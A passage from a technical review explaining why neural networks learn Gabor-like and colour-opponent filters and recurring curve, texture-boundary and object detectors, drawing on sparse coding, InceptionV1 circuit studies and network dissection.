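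Requiring filter outputs to be independent can single out particular axes, which requiring them only to be uncorrelated cannot do. Suppose two independent causes have equal variance and an excess kurtosis of 6 each. The output of a filter that responds to only one cause has an excess kurtosis of 6, while the output of a filter that responds to an equal mixture of the two has 3, because mixing independent variables makes them more Gaussian. Rotating the filters away from the causes therefore lowers the kurtosis of their outputs, even though the outputs stay uncorrelated.

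The method squashes each output with a logistic function, *y* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), and maximises the joint entropy of the squashed outputs:

$$H(\mathbf{y}) = \sum_i H(y_i) - I(\mathbf{y})$$

The entropy is high if each output spreads evenly over its range and if *I*, the information the outputs share, is low. When the logistic curve roughly matches the distribution of the causes, maximising *H* also removes the shared information. The update after each batch of patches is

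$$\Delta W \propto \left(\mathbf{1} + (1-2\mathbf{y})\mathbf{u}^{T}\right)W$$

where **1** is the identity matrix.

The program learned 144 filters from 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, taken from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most filters were localised and oriented, and training from several random starting points gave qualitatively similar results. The excess kurtosis of their outputs averaged 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for the centre-surround filters. The filters covered a narrower range of scales than Olshausen and Field's basis functions, and many were thin edge detectors. Part of this difference came from preprocessing. When Bell and Sejnowski ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered images, it produced Gabor patches at several scales.

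Sparse coding and independent component analysis have different goals but learn similar filters, and *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) offers a reason. Hebbian learning strengthens a weight when its input and the unit's output are active together. In the nonlinear version, the output first passes through a nonlinear function. The paper shows that both methods can take this form, and that a broad class of these functions yields oriented filters on natural images. If so, the exact objective matters less than sensitivity to more than pairwise correlations.

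It is less clear whether the filters are efficient. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compared independent components with principal components and with random filters that also remove correlations. The distinctive shape of the independent components gave no clear advantage in reducing redundancy. This weakens the claim that V1 has oriented cells because they save capacity. However, the statistics of photographs could still lead a network to learn these filters, even if they don't make it more efficient.

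### Luminance and colour axes

The same reasoning applied to colour channels gives colour-contrast filters, and here correlations do most of the work. The eye has long-, medium- and short-wavelength cones (L, M and S). The sensitivities of L and M overlap heavily, so their responses to a scene correlate more with each other than with those of S. Suppose that every response has variance 1, that L and M correlate at 0.95, and that each correlates with S at 0.8. One component follows at once:

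$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.95&0.8\\0.95&1&0.8\\0.8&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=0.05\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

One component is L minus M, the red-green axis. Because L and M are interchangeable in the matrix, the other two components must weight them equally. One of these adds the responses of all three cone types and measures brightness. The other must be at right angles to it, so it sets L and M against S, contrasting yellow with blue.

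A camera's channels give slightly different axes. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between red and green, 0.9 between green and blue, and 0.8 between red and blue, which are further apart in the spectrum.

| Input channels | Component | Contrast | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | L + M + 0.94 S | Light and dark | 90% |
| Cones | L + M − 2.13 S | Yellow and blue | 8% |
| Cones | L − M | Red and green | 2% |
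| Camera | R + 1.04 G + B | Light and dark | 91% |
| Camera | R − B | Orange and blue | 7% |
| Camera | R − 1.93 G + B | Magenta and green | 2% |

The correlations are illustrative, but their exact values do not affect the signs of the weights. The camera's two colour axes are close to the contrasts common in first layers, orange against blue and green against magenta. However, variance does not predict which contrast is more common. Green-magenta has the smallest variance here, but it was the main axis in the networks of Harris and colleagues.

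Sparseness supports the same separation of colour from brightness. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) found heavy tails along the colour axes of every dataset examined, and lighter tails than a Gaussian along the light-dark axis. In a set of natural images from Kyoto, excess kurtosis was 6.66 and 23.39 on the two colour axes and −0.88 on the light-dark axis. Most pixels are nearly grey, and a few are strongly coloured. The filters' spatial shape still depends on higher-order statistics. *Natural Image Coding in V1* found that both principal and independent components of colour patches were colour-opponent, but only the independent components were localised and oriented.

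### Classifiers with no sparsity term

AlexNet's training objective rewarded correct labels and had no term for sparseness or independence. Yet Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) found in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that its first-layer filters resemble independent components of ImageNet patches and look nothing like the principal components. They also tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer outputs in three convolutional networks during training. The kurtosis was near zero at first, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off. In AlexNet, Gabor-like filters began to form during that rise.

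The resemblance and the timing suggest that training on labels finds the same non-Gaussian structure, but neither shows that the structure causes the filters. A controlled experiment by Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, is stronger evidence. They trained small networks to distinguish two classes of artificial images whose correlations extended over different distances. Every unit received input from every pixel, so nothing in the architecture favoured local filters, whereas AlexNet's filters can't extend beyond an 11-pixel window. When the images had sharp transitions, the units developed localised filters. With Gaussian images that had the same covariances, the filters remained spread out.

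Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how gradient descent could produce this result. For a single ReLU unit with weights **w**, trained to output 0 for one class and 1 for the other, they showed that early in training

$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} \approx \varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{T}\Sigma_1\mathbf{w}}}\right) - (\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\mathbf{w}$$

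Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes, and τ sets the speed of learning. The second term depends only on correlations and limits the size of the weights. The function φ acts on each position separately and depends on the distribution of pixel values. For Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line, so the equation contains only covariance matrices and an overall scale, and nothing in it favours a local pattern. For pixels that are always −1 or +1, φ curves upwards. An input of 0.5 gives 0.44 and one of 0.9 gives 0.96, so an input 1.8 times as large has an effect 2.2 times as large. Positions where the filter is already strong therefore strengthen faster than the others, and a random bump in the starting weights grows into a localised filter.

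Sparse coding learns filters whose outputs have heavy tails, whereas localisation in Lufkin and colleagues' model is strongest when the pixel values have very light tails, with an excess kurtosis of −2. The two conditions are compatible, because a scene of flat light and dark regions has light-tailed pixel values and heavy-tailed edge responses. Brightness in the Kyoto images has negative excess kurtosis, which is the sign the model requires.

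Even so, the model produces only a local bump and does little to explain why the filter should have a Gabor's parallel stripes at one orientation. The theory also describes early training on a two-class task, which is very different from training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A network must also find non-Gaussian directions from a practical number of samples. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA, the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis, needs a number of samples that grows as the fourth power of the input dimension *d*. For stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains deep networks, the number can grow as *d*² if the objective is suitably smoothed. For the 363 inputs of an AlexNet filter, *d*² is about 130,000 and *d*⁴ about 17 billion, though these figures illustrate growth rates and are not actual sample counts. The proof concerns artificial data with one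 hidden direction. On ImageNet patches, FastICA succeeded with on the order of *d*² samples, which Ricci and colleagues attribute to how strongly non-Gaussian real images are.

### Symmetry under translation and rotation

Another explanation is that a classifier benefits from features that are easy to make insensitive to position, since moving a cat to the left does not change its label. Sinusoids have this property. Shifting an image changes the phase of its match with a sinusoid but not the strength. A sine and a cosine filter of the same frequency can therefore together measure how much of that frequency an image contains, wherever the pattern is.

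*Harmonics of Learning* (2023) turned this observation into a theorem. If a model from a broad class is invariant to a group of transformations, its weights must contain the Fourier features of that group. For shifts that wrap around at the border, these are ordinary sinusoids. For rotations about a fixed centre, they are patterns that repeat a whole number of times around a circle, like the spokes of a wheel.

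Neither kind of pattern is a Gabor. The paper treats Gabors as localised versions of Fourier features, but exact invariance does not explain why they are localised, and neither do translation-invariant correlations. Photographs also do not wrap around at their edges, and classifiers are rarely invariant to large rotations. Symmetry explains the variety of filters in a layer more convincingly. If edges occur at every position and angle, a shifted or rotated copy of a useful filter is also useful, so a network should learn many orientations and phases of the same basic shape.

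### Noise during training

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) obtained similar filters without any penalty on activity. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from copies with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. With no noise, the weights looked random. Gabor-like filters began to appear at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and were clearest between 0.3 and 1.5, along with centre-surround filters.

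They derived the effect by averaging the reconstruction error over the noise, which adds three terms to the training loss. The first is smallest when a unit's summed input is far from zero, where noise can't easily switch the unit on or off. The second is larger for units that are on, because ReLU blocks the noise in units that are off. The third grows when active units have similar weights, since they then pass on the same noise. The best compromise is a unit that stays off for most images and responds strongly to a distinctive pattern. Gabor filters suit this role because their outputs on photographs are heavy-tailed, so a threshold can easily separate strong responses from noise.

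Noise is therefore sufficient in this setting, but it isn't necessary, since AlexNet learned its Gabors without added pixel noise. When Bricken and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with noise and then removed it, accuracy on new images was about 62%, compared with 82% for a version trained without noise. They suspect that noisy training doesn't work well with convolutional layers. The comparison with biological receptive fields was also only visual. Ordinary training has other randomness, such as the choice of images in each batch, but the derivation covers only noise in the input.

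### Comparison with recorded simple cells

The efficient-coding theories made their name by reproducing V1 cells, so Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, compared their filters with recordings from macaques. Ringach measured 107 simple cells, discarded 37 whose measurements may have been unreliable, mostly because of eye movements, and fitted a Gabor function to each of the other 70. The comparison used two numbers:

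$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f$$

The envelope's widths across and along the stripes are measured in stripe periods. A cell with both widths near zero has a receptive field like a round blob, and a cell with a large width across the stripes, *n*ₓ, has a receptive field with many stripes.

The Gabor function fitted the cells' receptive fields well, and the shapes of these fields lay roughly along a single curve, from blobs to fields with several stripes. The filters from independent component analysis clustered at one point, with more stripes than the recorded cells. Those from sparse coding varied more, but the vast majority also had too many stripes. Neither theory produced many blobs, which are common in macaque V1. The recorded cells tended to be either symmetric or antisymmetric about their centre, with few in between. The sparse coding filters tended to be antisymmetric,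 as did the well-tuned cells.

Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories, because their predictions depend on the choice and preprocessing of training images, the algorithm and whether the images move. Later work exploited this freedom:

- *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing* obtained a considerable share of filters close to the blob end of Ringach's plot, after excluding filters too small to fit.
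- *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* accounted for the diverse shapes of simple cells with spiking units that learn only from information available at each connection.
- Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013), in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?*, changed the image model so that components could hide one another instead of adding together. Many filters remained Gabor-like, but the predicted shapes differed significantly from those of the additive model and the code was much sparser.
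- *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2019) notes that sparse codes with no more units than input dimensions learn mostly Gabors. More complex and varied codes described macaque cells better than Gabors did.

The replies show that Ringach's mismatch does not refute sparse coding in general. They also make the theory harder to test, because adjusting the penalty, the number of units and the image model gives researchers many chances to match known data. Evidence for the theory's central assumption is also mixed. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* cites reports of both sparse and dense activity in the cortex. The mismatch matters less for artificial networks, because image statistics could explain their filters even if those filters don't resemble V1.

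### Unnatural training images

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for images without the statistics of photographs. Under sparse coding, the filters should match whatever sparse components the images contain. Olshausen and Field tested this with artificial images built from a few random pixels, a few gratings or a few Gabors. Their program recovered single pixels, full-width gratings and Gabors, respectively. The sparse objective is therefore not inherently biased towards Gabors. It produces them from photographs because photographs contain local, oriented structure.

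Under both the efficient-coding and gradient-descent accounts, localised filters should have no advantage for images with realistic correlations but no edges, and Ingrosso and Goldt found this with their Gaussian controls. A harder test multiplies each Gaussian image by its own random contrast, which gives the pixel values heavy tails but adds no edges. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that networks would fail to learn localised filters from distributions of this type, called elliptical, and simulations with many units confirmed it. Positive kurtosis is therefore not enough to produce localised filters. Independent component analysis should fail too, because whitening makes an elliptical distribution the same in every direction.

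The symmetry account predicts unlocalised waves when the data wrap around. *Harmonics of Learning* cites several such cases, including networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero after a maximum, like hours on a clock. Under the noise account, units should specialise in the high-variance features of their training data. Earlier denoising networks trained on handwritten digits learned Gabor-like filters, which Bricken and colleagues consider easy to interpret as pen-stroke detectors. Sparse coding would also predict stroke detectors, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

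Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three sparse coding models on input that imitated six abnormal conditions in which researchers had raised animals. In every condition, the models reproduced the changes observed in the animals' receptive fields. This supports the idea that receptive fields are learned from image statistics, but the three models did about equally well, so the results do not favour any one version of that learning.

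The correlation argument would explain why most colour opponency disappeared when Harris and colleagues shuffled the channels of their training images. Shuffling gives all pairs of channels the same correlation on average, so no colour axis has more variance than any other.

Natural image statistics do not guarantee Gabor filters, however. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* shows colour patches instead. Its CIFAR-10 photographs also contain edges, so the outcome must depend on something else as well, such as filter size, image resolution or the length of training.

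## Which detectors of curves, textures and boundaries recur in the next layers?

Researchers can't view filters beyond the first layer as pictures, and much of what they know about the next few layers comes from one network, InceptionV1. In 2020 a group based mainly at OpenAI began publishing a close study of the network's roughly 10,000 units in the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill. The group also found two families of its detectors in several other convolutional networks. One family responds to curves, and the other to fine texture next to a smooth area. The group thoroughly tested what these units do in InceptionV1 but compared networks mostly by eye.

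### Unit families in InceptionV1

The Circuits survey of early vision covers the 1,056 units in the first five layers. It sorts most of them into neuron groups, or families, whose members detect variations of one thing, such as the same pattern at different angles.

| Layer | Units | Typical families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor and colour-contrast filters |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Complex Gabors, coarse patterns, colour contrast |
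| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency detectors |
| mixed3b | 480 | Larger curves, spirals, object boundaries, fur, eyes, small heads |

The number of families grows quickly across layers. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, two families account for 85% of the first layer's filters, while mixed3b has more than a dozen families.

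The researchers sorted the units by hand, using synthesised images, the photographs that activated each unit, and the unit's weights to and from neighbouring layers. They spent months on some units and minutes on others. They suspect that some families are real groupings in the network, but regard many as just convenient categories. Automatic labels also have problems. Network dissection matched one mixed3b unit most closely with cats, although the unit appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

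*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) partially checks the hand-sorting with an automatic search for tuning dimensions, the image properties that explain much of the variation in a group's activations. The method gave correct results for an artificial set of Gabor filters and for InceptionV1's first two layers. This check does not cover curve detectors, which first appear in the third layer.

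### How edges become curves

Second-layer units called complex Gabors respond to an edge whichever side is dark. For example, a unit can add the outputs of a Gabor filter that responds when the dark side is on the left and a sign-flipped copy that responds when it is on the right. Complex Gabors also combine Gabors at slightly different offsets, so small shifts of the edge matter less.

The third layer, conv2d2, has filters three positions wide, so it can combine edges from neighboring positions. Filters that combine edges in a row detect lines, and filters that combine edges whose angle changes from one position to the next detect tiny curves. In mixed3a, lines and tiny curves combine into early curve detectors. Full curve detectors in mixed3b combine these early detectors with lines and respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels.

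*Zoom In* (Olah et al.) shows the 5 × 5 grid of weights connecting an early curve detector to a full curve detector with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along an arc, so the full detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative along the arc.

As a simplified example, suppose the arc covers five positions. At each position, the matching early detector has a weight of 1 and the opposite one has a weight of −1. An arc with the right orientation activates the matching detector at 1 in all five positions, for a sum of 5. An arc that bends the other way touches only the middle position, where it activates the opposite detector. The sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A straight line also touches only the middle position. If it activates both early detectors at 0.4, their contributions cancel.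 In InceptionV1, the cancellation is incomplete, and curve detectors still respond weakly to straight edges near their preferred angle.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found that the pattern of weights in a curve detector rotates with the angle the detector prefers, so anyone who understands one detector largely understands the others. However, the researchers show only four detectors, 90 degrees apart, which they picked for their clean weights. The displayed weights are the product of two successive convolutions and leave out the ReLU between them. Many smaller weights remain unexplained.

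### Tests of the curve detectors

The Circuits researchers focused on ten curve units in mixed3b. Images synthesized to activate these units always showed curves, even when the program also rewarded variety. Photographs gave less clear evidence. One unit was active in about 11% of cases, and its strongest activations often came from clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. A researcher sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the unit's activations. The strongest activations came from curves, but weak activations were far more common, and many came from images labelled as unrelated. Weighted by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

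The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise. When it visualised which mixed3a units had contributed to an activation, faint curves appeared in many of the images labelled as unrelated. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's own activations to correct the human labels meant to test them.

Drawn stimuli avoid the labelling problem because their orientation and radius are known. Some simple drawings raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Colour and brightness had little effect. Sharp angles activated the units less than curves did, and activation increased as the researchers rounded the corners, so the units do not respond equally to any shape at the right orientation. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, its activation fell and that of the next unit in the family rose.

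The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are less stable than their average tuning suggests.

In a more demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the detectors from scratch. In *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the sequence from Gabors to lines to curves. Its units approximated those of InceptionV1 on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. The network has about 50,000 parameters but lacks InceptionV1's tolerance of colour and texture. These steps are therefore enough to detect simple drawn curves, but some of InceptionV1's unexplained weights may matter for photographs.

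### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of fifteen units in mixed3a that the researchers did not expect. These units respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth (low spatial frequency). A typical example is the feathers on a hummingbird's head against a blurred background. The units also respond to brushed metal next to a shiny screen on the same music player, so they do not respond only to boundaries between objects.

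The researchers tested the units with drawn patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

The weights show how the units work. All fifteen units read from the same two sets of conv2d2 units, one active for fine patterns and the other for coarse ones. The researchers separated the two sets with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weight from input unit *c* at position *p* to detector *d* as

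$$W_d(c,p) \approx h(c)\,a_d(p) + l(c)\,b_d(p)$$

The nonnegative numbers *h*(*c*) and *l*(*c*) give each input unit's share in the high- and low-frequency factors. The spatial patterns *a* and *b* differ between detectors and can have positive or negative values.

Suppose a detector's weights *a* for the high-frequency factor are −1 on the left and +1 on the right, and its weights *b* for the low-frequency factor have the opposite signs. If an image is smooth on the left and finely textured on the right, the low-frequency factor has an activation of 1 on the left and the high-frequency factor has an activation of 1 on the right, so the weighted sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives −1 + 1 = 0. The mirror image gives −2, which becomes 0 after ReLU. Rotating *a* and *b* produces a detector for another direction, although neither factor depends much on orientation.

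To check that the factors were general, the researchers drew patterns of a single frequency at many angles. One factor responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the angle had little effect on either. InceptionV1 compresses its channels before mixed3a, which might help produce such clean factors, but the researchers found similar factors in networks without this compression.

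### Textures and object boundaries

The texture detectors that supply these two factors vary widely. Besides units for fine and coarse patterns, conv2d2 has units for hatching and for repeated Gabor-like stripes. A few respond to one texture on one side of their receptive field and a different texture on the other. By mixed3b there are also oriented fur detectors, which combine simpler fur detectors in an arrangement where the hairs converge, as they do at a parting. The Circuits researchers suspect that this circuit is specific to ImageNet, which has many pictures of dogs.

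Object boundary detectors in mixed3b combine several of the earlier families. One unit for vertical boundaries receives input from detectors of edges, colour contrasts and line endings, and from high-low frequency detectors. It responds similarly whichever side has the finer texture. Of the 20 mixed3b units with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors, eight help detect boundaries. This role helps explain why training might produce high-low frequency detectors, since photographs often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

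### The same families in other networks

Olah and colleagues presented curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four convolutional networks side by side. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* later added InceptionV4 and gave the units' depth as the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Depth of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
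| AlexNet | Shown | Shown | 29% |
| InceptionV1 | Shown | Shown | 33% |
| VGG19 | Shown | Shown | Not given |
| ResNetV2-50 | Shown | Shown | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Not shown | Shown | 33% |

The similar depths are suggestive but imprecise, because AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving by one layer changes the relative depth by more than ten percentage points. The researchers matched units by what the units appeared to detect and presented images synthesised for them. They did not report how well the activations of matched units agreed, how many networks they had examined, or results for an untrained baseline. Synthesised images can also mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues showed. The comparison therefore supports only the loosest kind of convergence, that the same kinds of detector appear, and does not establish a one-to-one match between units.

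Two findings show similarities between networks beyond the appearance of their detectors. The group factorised the weights of high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet, and in each network found a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor with opposite spatial patterns. This comes close to meeting Olah and colleagues' standard for universality, which requires the same wiring as well as the same feature. The other finding is that curve detectors in many models, including some trained on the scene photographs of Places365, respond slightly more when short lines run at right angles to the curve. Researchers have no settled explanation, but two networks are less likely to share this quirk by coincidence than to share a general preference for curves.

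There is less evidence that high-low frequency detectors recur in networks trained on different images. In an AlexNet trained on Places, the group found candidates for only three directions rather than a full family. It published no similar comparison for most texture or boundary detectors. The group planned an article comparing curve detectors across models, but Distill's list of the series does not include one.

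Olah, Cammarata and colleagues trained an ImageNet network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies each and the other half had to ignore rotation. As they predicted, it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's families for curves, boundaries, oriented fur and divots, which are sharp curves that stick out. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so only the kinds of feature are evidence of recurrence. The network's accuracy was very poor, its design was roughly modelled on InceptionV1, and people again judged the matches by eye.

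### Are the examples selective?

Researchers who look through thousands of units can easily find a few that fit their hypothesis. The tuning tests partly address this problem because they measure responses to a whole range of drawn stimuli instead of a few chosen photographs. A separate measurement checks whether the families exist only in the researchers' classification.

Many InceptionV1 layers have parallel branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, counted where each family was located. One branch of mixed3b, with filters five positions wide, holds 96 of the layer's 480 units and contains all 30 of its curve-related units. If the units were placed at random, the probability would be

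$$\prod_{i=0}^{29}\frac{96-i}{480-i} \approx 2\times10^{-23}$$

All nine mixed3a units that contrast colour with black and white are in a single branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 units. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 100 million.

Filter width could be part of the reason, since a wider filter can cover more of a curve. But the mixed3a branch with equally wide filters has no curve units, even though the neighbouring layers contain similar features. Voss and colleagues suggest that the early part of a branch learns features useful to the later part, and the later part learns to use them.

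The counts make it very unlikely that "curve-related" is an arbitrary label, though they rely on labels the researchers assigned by hand and cover only one network. Voss and colleagues report that curve branches seem common in other networks, but describe that evidence as anecdotal.

The evidence of recurrence is better for an earlier stage. In the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches, the strongest pattern separated colour units from black-and-white ones. The same pattern appeared whether the network had trained on ImageNet or Places365. AlexNet's two streams may therefore expose a division that also exists in undivided layers. No similar measurement shows how reliably families of curve or boundary detectors recur across networks.

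### Curve orientations missing from single units

The ten curve detectors cover orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, partly fill these gaps. The missing orientations could still be represented as directions across several units.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. These approximate a layer's activations **x** as

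$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a learned direction, and each *f* is that direction's activation. A penalty keeps most *f* values near zero, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, but the input is a layer's activations instead of an image. Gorton trained the autoencoders on ImageNet activations from the same five layers. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the 96-unit branch and had eight times as many directions as units.

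On drawn curves, some of the autoencoder's directions closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no single unit covered. The autoencoder split one double-curve unit mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve ones strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was a flaw in the decomposition. The autoencoder also split a boundary unit that responded more strongly to fur into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

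A comparison of single units can therefore underestimate what two networks share. Gorton presents these results as examples, not a systematic survey. They come from one network, so they do not show that the same directions recur in other networks.

The branch counts also need a caveat, because autoencoders trained on all the branches of mixed3b found many features distributed across branches. Even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the curve branch, though curve detectors were still among the most concentrated features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of features distributed across layers.

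### Similar cells in mice and monkeys

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be very strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists then found. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since found something similar. They trained a convolutional network to predict the responses of mouse V1 neurons, used it to synthesise 20 very different images for each neuron, and showed these images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to each neuron's best image.

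For many neurons, one part of each image could show any section of a fine texture, while the other had to contain a particular coarse pattern. The boundary between the two parts tended to coincide with object boundaries in photographs. These neurons only partly match InceptionV1, whose low-frequency factor responds to coarse patterns in general rather than to a specific one. Ding and colleagues also found cells that respond to any section of a preferred texture. *Efficient coding of natural images in the mouse visual cortex* reports that selectivity for textures is stronger in a secondary visual area than in V1.

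*Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* describes cells in macaque visual areas V2 and V4 that signal the borders of objects. These cells respond differently depending on which side of the border the object is on. InceptionV1's boundary detectors often respond to a change in texture regardless of its direction, so cells and units that both help find boundaries don't necessarily detect the same feature.

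## Do different networks develop detectors for the same objects and parts?

Deeper units can respond to whole objects and their parts, such as dogs, airplanes and wheels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found such units in a network trained only to classify scenes, without object labels. Researchers later automated the search so they could compare many networks by the same measure instead of by eye. All the major convolutional designs they tested have object detectors, often for the same objects. However, the objects detected depend heavily on the training images, and two units with the same label may compute different things.

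### How network dissection labels a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures how well each unit marks out a known concept in images. It uses Broden, a labelled image set that combines several existing collections. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues) gives Broden's size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

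The program runs every image through the network and finds, for each unit, the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. Activation maps in deep layers are coarse (13 by 13 in AlexNet's last convolutional layer), so the program enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image and interpolates between neighbouring values. The pixels above the threshold form the unit's mask. The score of unit *k* for concept *c* is the intersection over union (IoU):

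$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M* is the unit's mask on image *x*, *L* is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The sums include only images that have labels of the same category as *c*.

Suppose these images contain 100,000 pixels. The unit's mask covers 500 of them, 1,200 are labelled "dog", and 200 are both. The union has 500 + 1,200 − 200 = 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,500, or about 0.13. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

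The cut-off of 0.04 is low. In this example, 66 shared pixels would meet it, so 87% of the mask could lie outside dogs. An overlap of 66 pixels is still far better than chance, since a randomly placed mask would share about six. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

They also checked the labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 types of scene. Raters could give a valid description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For these units, a second group accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%, so the method is most reliable for deep layers.

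### Object detectors in different architectures

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of ResNet, a much deeper network.

| Network | Training images | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
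| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

ResNet-152 has eight times as many units in this layer as AlexNet, but detectors for only two to four times as many objects. Many of its units share a label. When trained on ImageNet, it has about 11 detectors per object, compared with about two in AlexNet.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* ranks ResNet-152 first by number of unique detectors for concepts of all kinds, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG-16 has the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. Width explains only part of the ranking. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 made little difference.

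These totals do not show whether the networks detect the same things. The project page for *Network Dissection* compares three networks trained on Places365 more directly, by showing the best-scoring units for five objects in each.

| Object | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Train | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Plant | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
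| Airplane | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

All three networks have detectors for all five objects, and their best dog detectors score almost the same, although Places365 labels scenes, not animals. This is good evidence that similar detectors recur across architectures. However, the networks were trained on the same photographs and scene labels, and the researchers chose the five objects as illustrations.

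A network's starting weights seem to have little effect on how many detectors it develops. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on Places205 three more times from different random weights and found similar numbers of total and unique detectors. They did not report whether the same concepts appeared each time.

### Training images and tasks

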